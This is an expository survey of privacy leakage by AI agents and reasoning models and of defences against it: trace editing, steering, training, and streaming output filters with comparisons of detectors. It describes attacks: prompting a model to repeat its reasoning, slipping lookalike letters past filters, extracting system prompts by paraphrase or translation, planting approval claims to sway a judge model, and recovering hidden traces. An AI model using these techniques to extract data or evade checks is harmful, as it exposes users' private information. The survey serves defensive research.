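Redaction works on individual pieces of information, but a model can infer private facts by combining pieces that reveal nothing separately. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that prepares an expense report. The bank statement shows a restaurant charge, and the calendar shows a matching lunch. The contacts list identifies the guest as a recruiter at a competitor, and the search history includes "non-compete validity". The assistant infers that the user may be looking for another job and includes this in a report to the user's manager.

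The researchers built 1,000 cases of this kind. In each, a model can reach the sensitive conclusion only by combining two to five tool results, and the user's task doesn't require that conclusion. Six models completed 98.0% of the tasks on average but disclosed the conclusion in 88.6% of cases. The disclosure rate rose from 78.7% when the conclusion depended on two results to 93.4% when it depended on five. The cases were designed to contain this risk, so the figures don't estimate how often it arises in everyday use.

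The researchers also ran four of the models with reasoning on and scored their answers and traces separately. Runs with reasoning off have no trace scores.

| Model | Answer leaks, reasoning off | Answer leaks, reasoning on | Trace leaks, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 88.7% | 82.9% | 81.6% |
| GLM-5.1 | 90.0% | 82.7% | 89.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 90.6% | 79.3% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 88.4% | 80.8% | 67.7% |
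| Average | 89.4% | 81.4% | 82.4% |

With reasoning on, the models' answers disclosed the conclusion somewhat less often, but it often appeared in the reasoning trace, and in 11% of cases it appeared only in the trace. Counting both answers and traces, the models exposed the conclusion in 92.4% of cases with reasoning on, slightly more than the 89.4% with reasoning off.

Removing the tools that the task didn't need barely reduced average leakage for Qwen3 32B and GPT-5.4, from 85.9% to 85.5%. In these cases, every necessary tool result contains both something the task requires and a fragment of the sensitive conclusion. A filter that looks for sensitive items would pass every fragment, because each one is harmless on its own. Redaction would have to work inside each result and remove whatever the task doesn't need. This would remove the search about non-compete clauses from the expense report,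 but not the lunch, because that is the expense the user wants to claim.

Instructions and training helped only partly. With reasoning on, the best of three privacy prompts lowered average leakage in answers from 81.4% to 69.8%, while task completion fell from 97.9% to 94.2%. Qiao and colleagues also trained Qwen3 32B on examples of safe and unsafe answers. On a separate set of 500 cases with reasoning off, its leakage fell from 78.4% to 64.8%. Long-term memory could make the problem worse by combining fragments from different conversations. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026) introduces a benchmark for this risk.

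## Keeping private data out of the reasoning

When Jane asks for a doctor's appointment, redaction has to leave in her age and asthma, and a reasoning model will probably repeat both in its reasoning. Reasoning suppression aims to prevent this. Researchers have tried four approaches, which need different kinds of access to the model.

| Approach | How it changes the trace | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
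| Instruction | The prompt tells the model to write placeholders | Any developer |
| Editing | Software removes private data from the trace before the model answers | Anyone who can insert text into the trace, such as the provider or someone running an open model |
| Steering | Software alters the model's activations before it starts to write | Whoever runs the model |
| Training | Further training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers it learned in earlier training | Whoever can train the model |

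If a reasoning trace contains no private data, the model may have ignored the data or used it without writing it down. Suppose Jane's assistant tells the clinic that her asthma makes the appointment urgent, but its trace never mentions asthma. The model must have got this detail from her profile. The trace doesn't reveal Jane's asthma, but readers can't use it to find out why the assistant called the appointment urgent.

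Most tests of reasoning suppression only look for private data in the text, so they can't distinguish a model that ignored the data from one that used it without mentioning it. A tester could check for this hidden use by changing one detail in the profile and seeing whether the answer changes, as Otroshi Shahreza did with yes-or-no questions about diagnoses.

### Telling the model to write placeholders

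In their profile test, Green and colleagues told models that they could refer to the user's details with placeholders, such as the word "age" in angle brackets, and stressed that neither the reasoning nor the answer should leak data the task didn't need. Across eight reasoning models, only 0.24% to 5.37% of traces contained a placeholder, while 19% to 78% contained private data.

The low placeholder figures alone don't prove that the models failed to follow instructions, because placeholders were optional and a trace without personal details doesn't need any. The private data figures are stronger evidence, but some traces containing private data may have been allowed, since the prompt prohibited only unnecessary data.

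In 74.8% of the 100 leaking traces the researchers labelled, the model recalled the one detail the question asked for. In another 16.5%, it recalled several details, and in 6.8% it referred to the user by name. The model typically wrote the detail down before considering whether to share it, although it needed to know only the kind of detail requested to decide.

Green and colleagues compare this to telling someone not to think of a pink elephant. The labels describe only the text, so they show that most leaks follow a simple pattern but not what inside the model produces it.

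Models also disregard instructions unrelated to privacy while reasoning. *ReasonIF* (2025) found that many leading models appeared to follow instructions in their answers but often failed to follow them in their reasoning traces. In tests for *From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning*, Qwen3 14B followed 89.9% of general instructions in its answers and 38.2% in its traces. The researchers expected such a gap because developers don't usually train models to follow instructions in their traces.

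Newer models haven't clearly solved the problem. Otroshi Shahreza added an instruction not to repeat personal data in the reasoning, but it did not significantly reduce hidden leaks in any of the models tested. An instruction takes the least effort of the four approaches and is the only one available to every developer, but in these tests the models mostly kept using the data and writing it down.

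### Editing the trace before the answer

Green and colleagues call their editing method RANA, short for "Reason, Anonymise, Answer". Once the model writes the marker that ends its reasoning trace, a detector based on GPT-4o mini finds the personal data, software replaces it with placeholders, and the model answers from the edited trace.

The method has to put the edited trace back into the model, so a developer who receives only a summary from a hosted model cannot use it. Even with the open DeepSeek models, the researchers had to change the software that formats conversations, because it normally deletes the trace at that point.

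The table gives the results for answers. Models whose names begin with "R1" are smaller models that DeepSeek trained on the output of its R1 model.

| Model | Utility, original | Utility, RANA | Privacy, original | Privacy, RANA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Llama 8B | 85% | 72% | 72% | 78% |
| R1-Llama 70B | 85% | 70% | 89% | 92% |
| R1-Qwen 14B | 82% | 67% | 88% | 92% |
| R1-Qwen 32B | 76% | 64% | 92% | 94% |
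| QwQ 32B | 80% | 78% | 87% | 87% |
| s1 32B | 77% | 67% | 86% | 86% |
| s1.1 32B | 86% | 83% | 68% | 78% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 61% | 66% | 95% | 95% |

On average, privacy rose by 3.13 points and utility fell by 8.13. Green and colleagues believe the placeholders make the models more cautious about sharing anything. Some of the utility may have been lost simply because a model can't copy a detail from its trace once a placeholder has replaced it.

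QwQ and DeepSeek-R1 gained no privacy, and they were the two models that took personal data mainly from the prompt. The researchers showed this with a swapping experiment. In one version, the profile in the prompt gave the user's gender as "Female". After the model had reasoned, software changed "Female" to "Woman" throughout the trace, and the model then wrote its answer. "Woman" in the answer meant the model had used the trace, while "Female" meant it had used the prompt.

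The researchers also ran the experiment with the two words swapped, in case a model preferred one of them, and with two formats for phone numbers. Most models favoured the prompt, and the trace had the least influence on QwQ and DeepSeek-R1. Removing a detail from the trace did not affect the copy these two relied on, which was in the prompt. This experiment can distinguish between using a detail and writing it in the trace, and it shows that a model can keep using data that no longer appears in its trace. s1 also gained no privacy and lost 10 points of utility, a result the researchers do not explain.

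RANA edits the trace only after the model has written the private data, so anyone who watches the trace as it appears will see that data. The detector also reads the unedited trace. Das, Chintha and colleagues (2026) object in *Chain-of-Sanitized-Thoughts* that this only moves the exposure from the reasoning model to the detector. If another company hosts the detector, that company would learn about Jane's asthma.

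*From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning* reports a test of RANA on six other models with an ideal detector, which was given a list of the private items beforehand. Privacy scores for the trace and answer together rose to 87–100%, while utility fell in 8 of 12 comparisons. However, the test searched for the same strings that the software had removed, so the traces were bound to score well. It could not detect a private detail that the model had reworded, or one that had shaped its reasoning before the edit. The models could still copy data from the context into the answer.

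### Rewriting the reasoning from the first leak

RANA replaces individual words but keeps the reasoning around them. *REDaCT* (Maccoby and Wang, 2026) instead discards everything from the first leak onwards and has the model write it again. The method is designed for *unlearning*, which aims to make a model behave as if it had never learned certain facts in training. The results therefore don't measure protection for data in the context, but the same procedure could be useful there.

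A small classifier checks the trace one sentence at a time, using the prompt and up to two earlier sentences to work out what words such as "she" refer to. When it finds a leak, software cuts the trace before that sentence and adds a *corrective embedding*, a set of numbers that enters the model where the next words would go but doesn't correspond to any words. The model continues from there, and the classifier checks the new text. This cycle can repeat up to three times. The classifier also checks the answer.

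Maccoby and Wang find the corrective embedding in advance by adjusting its numbers until the model tends to end its reasoning and say it doesn't know, and is less likely to continue with the leak. A third part of the training objective stops the model from drifting into unrelated reasoning. The model's own weights don't change.

They tested the method on two small models that had learned facts about fictional authors. With the 8-billion-parameter model, no answer revealed a fact the model was supposed to forget. Its reasoning traces scored between 0.977 and 1, where 1 means they contained none of those facts. Utility on other questions was 0.771 to 0.786, compared with 0.787 for the original model. Responses to questions about the forgotten authors took 5.9% longer. R²MU, an earlier method that changes the model's weights, also suppressed the facts but made the reasoning incoherent in at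 least 95% of cases.

Both REDaCT's classifier and its refusals would have to change for it to protect private context. The classifier is trained in advance to recognise particular facts, but an assistant receives a different profile from each user. REDaCT also refused every direct question about a forgotten author. Refusing is right for unlearning, but Jane's assistant needs to mention her asthma to the doctor without discussing it in the trace. A version for assistants would have to steer the model back to the task, which would probably add more delay, because REDaCT's small delay depends on its refusals being short.

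The facts also remain in the model's weights, and Maccoby and Wang describe the method as mitigation rather than deletion. When they asked indirect questions that drew on several forgotten facts, the answers still revealed nothing, but the lowest trace score fell to 0.921. These results are good evidence that the method suppresses the facts in text, but Maccoby and Wang did not test whether the facts still influenced the model internally.

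### Steering the model away from leaks

In *SALT*, Batra, Tillman and colleagues (2025) intervene before the model writes its first word. They compare the activations before reasoning traces that leak private data with the activations before clean traces, then shift the model's activations towards the clean ones.

They took 15% of the profile test from Green and colleagues and sorted the examples by whether the model's trace leaked. For each example, they recorded the activations at the last word of the prompt. They then calculated the average for each group and used the difference to steer new requests:

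- Ŝ = (μ_leak − μ_non) ÷ ‖μ_leak − μ_non‖
- H′ = H + λŜ

Here μ_leak is the average activation for the leaking examples and μ_non is the average for the others. Ŝ is the difference μ_leak − μ_non divided by its length. H is the activation for a new request, H′ is the activation after steering, and λ sets the size of the shift. Because Ŝ points towards leaking, λ has to be negative to reduce leaks, although the paper doesn't state its sign.

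Real activations consist of thousands of numbers, but the calculation is the same with two. If μ_leak is (5, 6) and μ_non is (2, 2), the difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so Ŝ is (0.6, 0.8). With λ = −2, a new activation of (4, 5) becomes (2.8, 3.4), which is closer to μ_non, the average for clean traces.

SALT makes its change once, in the model's last layer, at the last word of the prompt. The researchers used another 15% of the data to choose λ and tested the method on the remaining 2,912 examples.

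| Model | Traces that leak, original | Traces that leak, SALT | Utility, original | Utility, SALT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ 32B | 72.7% | 59.5% | 0.812 | 0.843 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.5% | 31.6% | 0.758 | 0.710 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen 1.5B | 7.7% | 5.3% | 0.106 | 0.109 |

Batra and colleagues describe these as reductions of 18.2%, 17.9% and 31.2%, but those figures are relative to each model's starting rate. The rates fell by 13.2, 6.9 and 2.4 percentage points, and nearly six in ten of QwQ's traces still leaked. The smallest model had the largest relative improvement, but its utility score was so low that it was barely doing the task.

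The results also depend on how the researchers counted leaks. On the same profile test, Green and colleagues found private data in 54.6% of QwQ's traces, while Batra and colleagues found it in 72.7% before steering. That gap is larger than SALT's effect, so SALT's scores are useful only for comparing the same model before and after steering.

SALT needs no retraining and adds little computation to each request, but it requires direct access to the activations and a separate steering direction for each model. The researchers steered only the last layer. Steering an earlier layer may work better, because the activations of leaking and clean examples differed most a few layers before the end.

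SALT probably changes what the model writes more than what it uses. The full profile is still in the context, and the model has already processed it by the last layer. In a standard language model, the last layer's output at one position determines only the next word, so a single change there would affect the rest of the trace mainly by changing how it begins. The test can't settle this, because its judge checked only whether private fields appeared in the trace, not whether they influenced the answer.

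### Training the model to reason privately

Das and colleagues tried to train models to keep private details out of their reasoning. They built 350 training examples about medicine and finance with help from GPT-4o. Each contains a question, a correct answer and a sample reasoning trace that leaves out or generalises the sensitive details. In one example, the prompt includes a patient's record and a request for the patient's home address and insurance number. The sample trace gives the reason the model should refuse, which is that both details are protected, without repeating either.

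The model learns to produce traces like these by imitation. The researchers trained a small set of added weights, called an *adapter*, and left the original weights unchanged. They compared the results with those of the untrained model when a long prompt instructed it to replace all personal data with placeholders immediately and to reason using only those.

They measured privacy by the share of tokens in the trace that repeated personal data from the prompt. They also had a language model score privacy from 0 to 100, with higher scores for fewer leaks.

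| Model | Private share, original | Private share, long prompt | Private share, trained | Judge's score, original | Judge's score, long prompt | Judge's score, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 5.0% | 5.8% | 0.1% | 93.1 | 98.6 | 96.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen 7B | 6.8% | 7.6% | 1.5% | 60.2 | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.0% | 1.3% | 0.8% | 66.5 | 79.9 | 91.7 |
| Phi-4 | 12.1% | 2.5% | 1.3% | 84.6 | 99.0 | 90.4 |
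| QwQ 32B | 8.2% | 4.1% | n/a | 77.6 | 97.1 | 81.7 |

(The paper reports a reduction for the trained QwQ that is larger than its starting value, which is impossible, so the table omits that result.)

Utility stayed above 95 out of 100 in every case. Das and colleagues conclude that a good prompt is enough for models that follow instructions well, while weaker models need training, and a later version of *Chain-of-Sanitized-Thoughts* repeats this. The conclusion fits the judge's scores but not the private shares, on which training did better for all four models with usable results. By that measure, the long prompt made GPT-OSS slightly worse.

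Neither measure is fully reliable. Like S_Priv, the private share depends on the length of the trace, and the researchers say their automatic detection needs human checking. The trained models also received a short privacy instruction, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of training.

Das and colleagues may also have given the long prompt an easier test than Green and colleagues gave the instructions that failed. Green and colleagues always asked for a personal detail, which prompted the model to recall it, whereas some of Das and colleagues' questions were unrelated to the personal data in the prompt.

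Das and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only the visible text and had no access to the model's internal representations. Some of their questions required private data, such as a medical history for a diagnosis. The high utility scores suggest that the trained models still used such data without writing it down, but these scores are averages and can't confirm this.

Training a model to reason about privacy doesn't necessarily keep private data out of its reasoning trace. *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a method for training models to reason about which flows of information are appropriate. The model writes several answers to each request, and training favours those that earn more reward than the group's average. According to *From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning*, models trained this way still reproduce private data in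 that reasoning.

### Training the model to follow instructions as it reasons

*From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning* describes a different kind of training, with no privacy examples. The researchers took DeepSeek-R1's solutions to simple maths problems and had another model rewrite the reasoning to follow an instruction, such as using bullet points or imitating Albert Einstein. They expected a model trained on these examples to also follow privacy instructions in its reasoning.

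Training for the trace reduced the share of instructions that Qwen3 14B followed in its answers from 89.9% to 54.4%. The researchers therefore trained two adapters, one for the trace and one for the answer, and used software to switch from the first to the second when the trace ended. The switch took about 13 milliseconds.

They then told six models to keep private data out of their traces. The combined privacy score for traces and answers rose by an average of 21.65 points on the password test and 22.69 on a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Qwen3 14B improved most on the password test, where the privacy score for its traces rose from 11.8% to 90.0%. The smallest model, Qwen3 1.7B, did worse on that test than before. All six models became much worse at maths. Qwen3 14B's accuracy on a harder set of problems fell from 45.0% to 28.0%.

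The password test gives unusually good evidence about whether the model stopped using the private data, because the model should still tell authorised users the confidential fact while leaving it out of its reasoning trace. After training, Qwen3 14B revealed the fact to 83.1% of users who gave the right password, up from 73.3%, even though its traces rarely contained private data. In most cases, it must have taken the fact directly from the context. The model could still use private data that it rarely wrote down, which is good for privacy but gives an overseer less to read.

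The researchers counted only exact copies of the private text, so they would have missed a paraphrase. They also tested how well a cleaner trace protects against the attack from Green and colleagues, which tells a model to repeat its reasoning. On the real conversations, the privacy score for the trained Qwen3 14B's answers fell from 86.7% to 41.8% under attack, while the untrained model's fell from 94.6% to 31.7%. Across the six models, training improved the score under attack by an average of only 3.47 points, and it lowered the larger Phi-4 model's score from 78.4% to 64.8%.

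## Filtering the output before release

A model that keeps private data out of its reasoning trace can still copy it from the context into its answer. An output filter can stop the data from reaching anyone else. Any developer can add one, because it needs only the output text, not access to the model's internals. But the filter has to recognise private data in free-form text, often while the user is waiting.

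### From generated text to released message

A filter can treat every message in the same way:

```
for attempt in 1 to 3:
    trace, answer = separate(generate())
    findings = detect(normalise(answer), recipient)
    decision = decide(answer, findings)       # pass, mask or regenerate
    log(time, types of findings, decision)    # never the matching text
    if decision is "pass": release(answer) and stop
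    if decision is "mask": release(mask(answer, findings)) and stop
log(time, "refuse")
release(standard refusal)
```

The separation step removes the reasoning trace and passes on only the answer. The normalising step then rewrites the answer in a standard form, because the same phone number can appear as 555-0142, as 555 0142 or with invisible characters between the digits. The filter has to record where each character was in the original answer, or it could mask the wrong part.

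A filter that doesn't normalise text can miss forbidden words. *Withholding the Completing Chunk* (Frost, 2026) describes a filter in commercial use that ignores case for the letters A to Z but normalises nothing else. A lookalike letter from another alphabet could therefore get a forbidden word past it.

The detection step needs the recipient's identity as input, since a person's age belongs in a message to their doctor but not in one to a restaurant. If the filter finds private information that doesn't belong, it can mask the detail, have the model write a new message, or refuse. Bedrock Guardrails, a filter from Amazon Web Services, can block a response or replace the private data with a tag, according to *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces new capabilities to safely build generative AI applications* (2025).

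Masking works when the message makes sense without the detail. A restaurant can still take a booking from "Jane Smith, aged [AGE], would like a table", even though it reads oddly. Generating a new message would read better, but it takes time and may repeat the leak, so the filter needs a limit on attempts. Refusing is the last resort, and it can also reveal private information. In Otroshi Shahreza's tests, one model refused questions about mental health far more often when the person had a diagnosis. Standard wording doesn't solve that problem, because the refusal itself hints at the diagnosis.

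The log should record what type of data was found and what the filter did, but not the data itself. Frost's filter has a test mode that runs two versions of the matching software side by side. When they disagree, it logs the policy, the rule and the position in the answer, but none of the generated text. Storing a hash, a scrambled version of the matching text, is also risky, because someone who obtained the log could hash all ten million seven-digit phone numbers and see which one matches.

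### Reasoning that ends up in the answer

Open reasoning models write a marker when they finish reasoning, and software usually treats everything after it as the answer. This fails when the model keeps reasoning after the marker. Green and colleagues searched answers for phrases that often open a reasoning trace, such as "Okay," or "I need to". They found reasoning in 5.55% of answers on average, in 6.0% for DeepSeek-R1 and in 26.4% for the worst model, s1. These figures are estimates, since an ordinary answer can also begin with "Okay," and reasoning can begin in other ways.

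Cutting the text at a different place only sometimes helps. In one of their examples, the researchers gave the model a finished trace, but it kept reasoning, wrote that the user was 34, added a second end marker and then refused to answer. Cutting at the last marker would have removed the age. But when DeepSeek-R1 resumed its reasoning in the restaurant case and revealed that the user was 41, the output as printed had only one end marker, so a filter would have to detect the age in the answer itself. If the end marker is missing altogether, the safest choice is to treat the whole output as reasoning and release none of it.

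Switching reasoning off doesn't reliably keep it out of the answer. *Beyond Correctness* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 2,415 questions about images to test 25 models whose reasoning can be switched off. Another model checked each answer for draft analysis, self-correction or other signs of unfinished working, but did not count short, polished explanations. All 25 models exposed reasoning in their answers more often with reasoning switched off than with it on.

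| Model | Answers with exposed reasoning, switch off | Answers with exposed reasoning, switch on |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.6 | 47.39% | 0.13% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 22.28% | 3.98% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18.93% | 1.93% |
| Seed-2.1-Pro | 8.90% | 1.72% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.29% | 0.00% |

This probably happens because a model with no separate place to reason does its reasoning in the answer. The researchers deliberately chose prompts that tend to cause such failures, so the rates don't describe ordinary use. They also scored how an answer reads, not whether it contains private data. Still, an assistant that works through Jane's profile in its answer will probably expose some of it.

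With reasoning turned off, rewarding Qwen3-VL-8B only for correct answers raised the share of its answers that exposed reasoning from 23.4% to 31.5%. Adding a penalty for such answers brought the share down to 17.2%, but training a model against a detector has its own risks.

### Text the user has already seen

Many assistants display an answer piece by piece as the model writes it, which is called *streaming*. A filter can't take back text that the user has already seen, so it has to delay some of the text before displaying it.

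Suppose the model writes Jane's phone number in three pieces: "555-", "01" and "42". A rule that looks for complete phone numbers can match only when the third piece arrives. Software that displays each piece before checking it reveals the whole number. Checking first allows it to withhold the "42", but the reader already has the rest and needs to try at most 100 endings. To protect the whole number, the filter must also hold back text that could be the start of a match.

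Frost's filter checks each piece of output before release and withholds the piece that completes a match, but it doesn't delay or retract earlier pieces. This is adequate for the policies it enforces, which forbid two expressions from appearing in the same answer, as long as the first is harmless without the second. It is inadequate for a phone number, because most of the digits could be released before the match is complete.

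Frost's filter matches patterns across pieces of output by recording how much of each pattern has matched so far. A simpler filter could keep the last 50 characters and search them again with each new piece, but it would miss some matches. A rule may look for an opening word and a closing word with any amount of text between them on the same line, so no fixed number of characters is enough.

A match can also turn out to be wrong when more text arrives. If an answer so far ends in "41", a rule for Jane's age matches, but the next piece may turn "41" into "410 Main Street". Frost's filter checks only the text it has so far, so it would block at "41". Waiting for one more character would avoid that false alarm but make the delay slightly longer.

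Pattern matching itself takes little time. In Frost's own tests on a 16,384-character answer arriving 64 characters at a time, his method took a median of 30.2 milliseconds in total, compared with 96.6 for searching the whole text again after each piece. With 512-character pieces, searching the whole text again was faster, taking 12.4 milliseconds compared with 29.4 for his method.

Filters that use a model are slower. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) divides the time the filter takes to decide by the time the main model takes to write a token. If the ratio is below 1, the filter can stop the next token before the user sees it. If the model writes a token every 20 milliseconds and the filter needs 50, the ratio is 2.5, and about two more tokens reach the user before the filter can react. A buffer can hold those tokens back, but the text then appears at the filter's speed, one token every 50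 milliseconds.

*Predict, Don't React* and *SentGuard* (2026) are about harmful content rather than private data, but the timing problem is the same. *SentGuard* checks each sentence while the model writes the next, so the user sees the text one sentence late. It reports that filters that check every token often raise false alarms because they judge fragments. Checking whole sentences should also help with personal data, since a sentence can show whether "Jordan" is a person or a country.

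Commercial tools let developers choose how much delay to accept. LiteLLM's *Bedrock Guardrails*, a guide to using Amazon's filter with the LiteLLM software, describes a default that withholds the whole answer until the scan is complete, then shows it all at once. Bedrock also has an asynchronous mode that shows users text immediately while the scan runs in the background. According to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*, the filter in that mode can block only text that comes after it detects a problem, and it cannot mask personal data. This makes asynchronous mode a poor choice for an assistant that handles private information.

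### Four ways to detect personal data

Ahrend and colleagues compared four kinds of detector on the outputs from their test of step-by-step prompts, which covered six models.

*Pattern rules* look for a recognisable form, such as an "@" in an email address or 12 to 19 digits in a card number. They caught every leaked card number, email address and MAC address (a code that identifies a network device), but no names, job titles or company names, which have no fixed form. They caught only 132 of 410 social security numbers, presumably because many didn't match the rule's pattern.

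A *trained classifier* learns from labelled examples which words and word pairs tend to appear in leaks. The one in this study learned from 2,220 examples. It caught 592 of 599 leaks of a person's sex but only 5 of 584 leaked names. Only a few words describe someone's sex, so they had probably appeared in the training examples, whereas most of the names had not.

*Entity recognition* uses a model to mark the parts of a text that refer to a person, a company or some other kind of thing. The researchers used GLiNER2, a small model with 205 million parameters. Developers use plain labels, such as "person" or "full name", to specify what the model should find.

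A *judge* is a language model instructed to read the output and decide whether it contains private data. The researchers tried OpenAI's o4-mini and Claude Opus as judges.

| Detector | Recall | Risk-weighted F1, average | Risk-weighted F1, lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern rules | 0.414 | 0.632 | 0.421–0.696 |
| Trained classifier | 0.321 | 0.310 | 0.118–0.500 |
| GLiNER2 | 0.560 | 0.841 | 0.619–0.982 |
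| o4-mini judge | 0.492 | 0.682 | 0.393–0.923 |
| Opus judge | 0.848 | 0.741 | 0.256–0.998 |

(The last column shows how much each detector's score varied with the model whose output it checked.)

F1 combines recall (here the share of leaks caught) with precision, the share of alarms that are real leaks. It is high only if both are high:

- F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Risk-weighted F1 gives more importance to more dangerous data. The researchers gave mild items such as names a weight of 1, medium ones such as phone numbers a weight of 3, and card and social security numbers a weight of 9. Suppose a detector has an F1 of 0.9 for mild items, 0.8 for medium ones and 0.3 for high-risk ones:

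- Unweighted: (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.3) ÷ 3 = 0.67
- Weighted: (1 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.8 + 9 × 0.3) ÷ (1 + 3 + 9) = 6 ÷ 13 = 0.46

The weighted score is lower because the detector does worst on the types of data where mistakes matter most. The weights are a judgement about harm, and different weights could change the ranking. In the study, two of the 11 types account for almost half of the total weight.

In Ahrend and colleagues' detailed counts, GLiNER2 caught 5,536 of 5,697 leaks. Averaged the same way as the study's other figures, these counts give a recall of about 0.96, higher than the Opus judge's. Ahrend and colleagues instead report a recall of 0.560 for GLiNER2 and conclude that the judge catches more leaks, while GLiNER2 protects high-risk data better. The counts do match the reported recall for the judge and the risk-weighted scores for both detectors.

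The judge's results varied most. It was nearly perfect on outputs from Llama 3.3 and Mixtral but scored 0.256 on outputs from DeepSeek-R1. In the DeepSeek-R1 outputs, it caught every name, job title and company name, but none of the 50 social security numbers, 100 IP addresses or 92 MAC addresses. The researchers suggest that DeepSeek-R1's long reasoning changes the data into forms that detectors miss.

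That explanation doesn't fit the MAC addresses. The study counted only exact copies as leaks, and the simple pattern rules found all 92. The judge missed every item of some types and none of others, which looks more like a systematic fault in how it handled those types. These judges date from 2025, and newer ones may do better, but a developer should test the filter separately on each type of data, using output from the model it will check.

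### False alarms

GLiNER2 caught almost every leak partly because it flagged almost every output. In the credit card test, only one of the 100 DeepSeek-R1 outputs contained a card number. GLiNER2 caught it, but its F1 of 0.020 means it also flagged nearly all of the 99 clean outputs. In the social security test, it caught all 50 leaks and flagged all 50 clean outputs. The pattern rules missed 37 of those 50 leaks but flagged no clean outputs.

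The test hardly penalises this behaviour, because most of the outputs in it contained a leak. The study's counts imply that a filter that blocked every output would have had an average risk-weighted F1 of about 0.79, above the Opus judge's 0.741. GLiNER2 scored within 0.04 of such a filter on five of the six models and was clearly better only on o3, at 0.93 compared with 0.57. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that either detector could tell a leak from a harmless message.

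Leaks are probably much rarer in everyday use, which makes false alarms a bigger problem. Suppose 100 of 10,000 messages contain a leak, and a filter catches 95% of leaks but also flags 5% of clean messages. It catches 95 leaks and flags 495 harmless messages, so about five in six of its alarms are false. Each false alarm leaves a user who did nothing wrong with a missing detail, a delay or a refusal. A developer has to test a filter on ordinary messages as well as leaks to find out whether it is usable.

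The study couldn't measure another kind of false alarm, in which a detector flags data that the recipient should get, such as Jane's phone number in the message to her doctor. A filter can avoid these false alarms by checking what the detector flags against the list of fields that the selection step approved for that recipient.

A developer who has the user's profile can also search the output for the stored values. This would catch "Jane Smith" without any model, but it works badly for short values because a search for "41" would also match prices, times and street numbers.

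### Combining detectors

Different detectors miss different things, so it makes sense to run two and flag a message if either finds something. The Opus judge's recall of 0.848 means it misses 15.2% of leaks, and GLiNER2's published recall of 0.560 means it misses 44%. If their errors were independent, about 6.7% of leaks (0.152 × 0.440) would get past both. With GLiNER2's recall of 0.96 from the detailed counts, the figure would be about 0.6%.

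Both figures are optimistic because two detectors often miss the same items. A strange format or an unusual context can make both fail, and an average over all types and models hides this weakness. For example, the judge missed all 92 of DeepSeek-R1's MAC addresses and GLiNER2 missed 19 of them, so both missed those 19, or 21%.

Adding the pattern rules would have closed that gap, because they caught all 92. A detector that uses little compute but works in a different way can be more useful than a second compute-heavy one with similar weaknesses. To find good combinations, developers need to count the leaks that both detectors miss in the same test, because that number can't be calculated from their separate recall figures.

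Letting either detector block a message also increases false alarms. If one wrongly flags 5% of clean messages and the other 10%, and their errors are independent, together they wrongly flag 14.5% (1 − 0.95 × 0.90).

A *cascade* avoids some of these false alarms. *PGuard* (2026), a filter for harmful content, runs a fast check on all text and sends only what it flags to a slower model that reasons about it. The slower model can overrule false alarms, and it runs on only a small share of the traffic. But it never checks the text that the fast check fails to flag, so a cascade catches fewer leaks than either detector would alone. If the errors of GLiNER2 and the Opus judge were independent, a cascade of the two would catch about 0.96 × 0.848, or 81% of leaks, compared with more than 99% if either could block text on its own.

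A filter can reasonably treat types of private data differently. A card number in a recognisable form can justify blocking the message at once, since the rules for detecting it are rarely wrong. A possible name or job title is better suited to a second check, because a false alarm is more likely and a miss does less harm.

### When the judge repeats the secret

A judge's own output can contain the data it is supposed to protect. While developing their judge, Ahrend and colleagues noticed that it tended to repeat its instructions and give long explanations, so they wrote a short prompt telling it not to quote or explain anything and to return only three fields: whether there was a leak, its confidence, and a replacement message.

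The prompt for the Opus judge still left a way for secrets to get out, because the third field in its example of a clean output contains the entire original text. If the judge misses a leak and follows that example, its reply will contain a second copy of the secret, which may end up in a log with different access rules. It would be safer for the judge to return only a yes or no and the type of data, and for ordinary software to mask the secret and discard anything else the judge writes.

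Whoever hosts the judge sees the full text before masking, as with the detector in RANA. GLiNER2 is small enough for developers to run on their own machines, so they don't have to send the text to another company.

An attacker may also try to influence the judge through the text it checks, for example with a sentence claiming that the message has already been approved for release. Ahrend and colleagues warn that a judge's prompt can become a target of attack, but they didn't test this. Such claims don't affect pattern rules, which is another reason to keep them as one of the detectors.

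### Matching the words of a system prompt

An operator who wants to keep a system prompt from users can have the filter check each answer for text copied from the prompt, such as any run of eight words that appears in both. This catches answers that recite the instructions but misses those that explain them in different words.

Suppose the prompt says "Never offer a refund above 50 dollars without approval from a manager." If the assistant tells a user that it can refund up to 50 dollars alone and needs a manager's approval for more, the user has learned the whole rule, but no run of eight words matches the prompt. A French translation would also get through, and so would a copy with hyphens between the letters, unless the filter normalises that copy first. Frost makes a similar point about his own filter, which follows its rules exactly but can't recognise a paraphrase the way a trained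 detector can.

Searching for shorter runs of words would catch more leaks, but it would also block answers that customers need. Someone asking for a refund should learn about the refund limit, and the assistant can hardly explain it without using words from the prompt. A judge model could look for the same meaning in different words, but it would need a copy of the system prompt, which it might then repeat. It would also have to decide which instructions a user may know about.

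Exact matching is useful against simple copying but can't keep instructions secret from someone who rephrases the request. That matters less if the operator has kept passwords and access rules out of the prompt. No filter that searches for text can catch clues in an answer's length or style, which can reveal a value the model never writes down.

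## Hiding the reasoning from users with summaries and encryption

An output filter can remove private data from an answer, but the reasoning trace may still contain it. The leading commercial providers withhold the trace and give developers a summary, an encrypted copy or both. Any private data is still in the trace, so withholding the trace works only as long as nobody outside the provider can recover it. In 2026, researchers recovered traces from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models.

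### Why providers hide the reasoning

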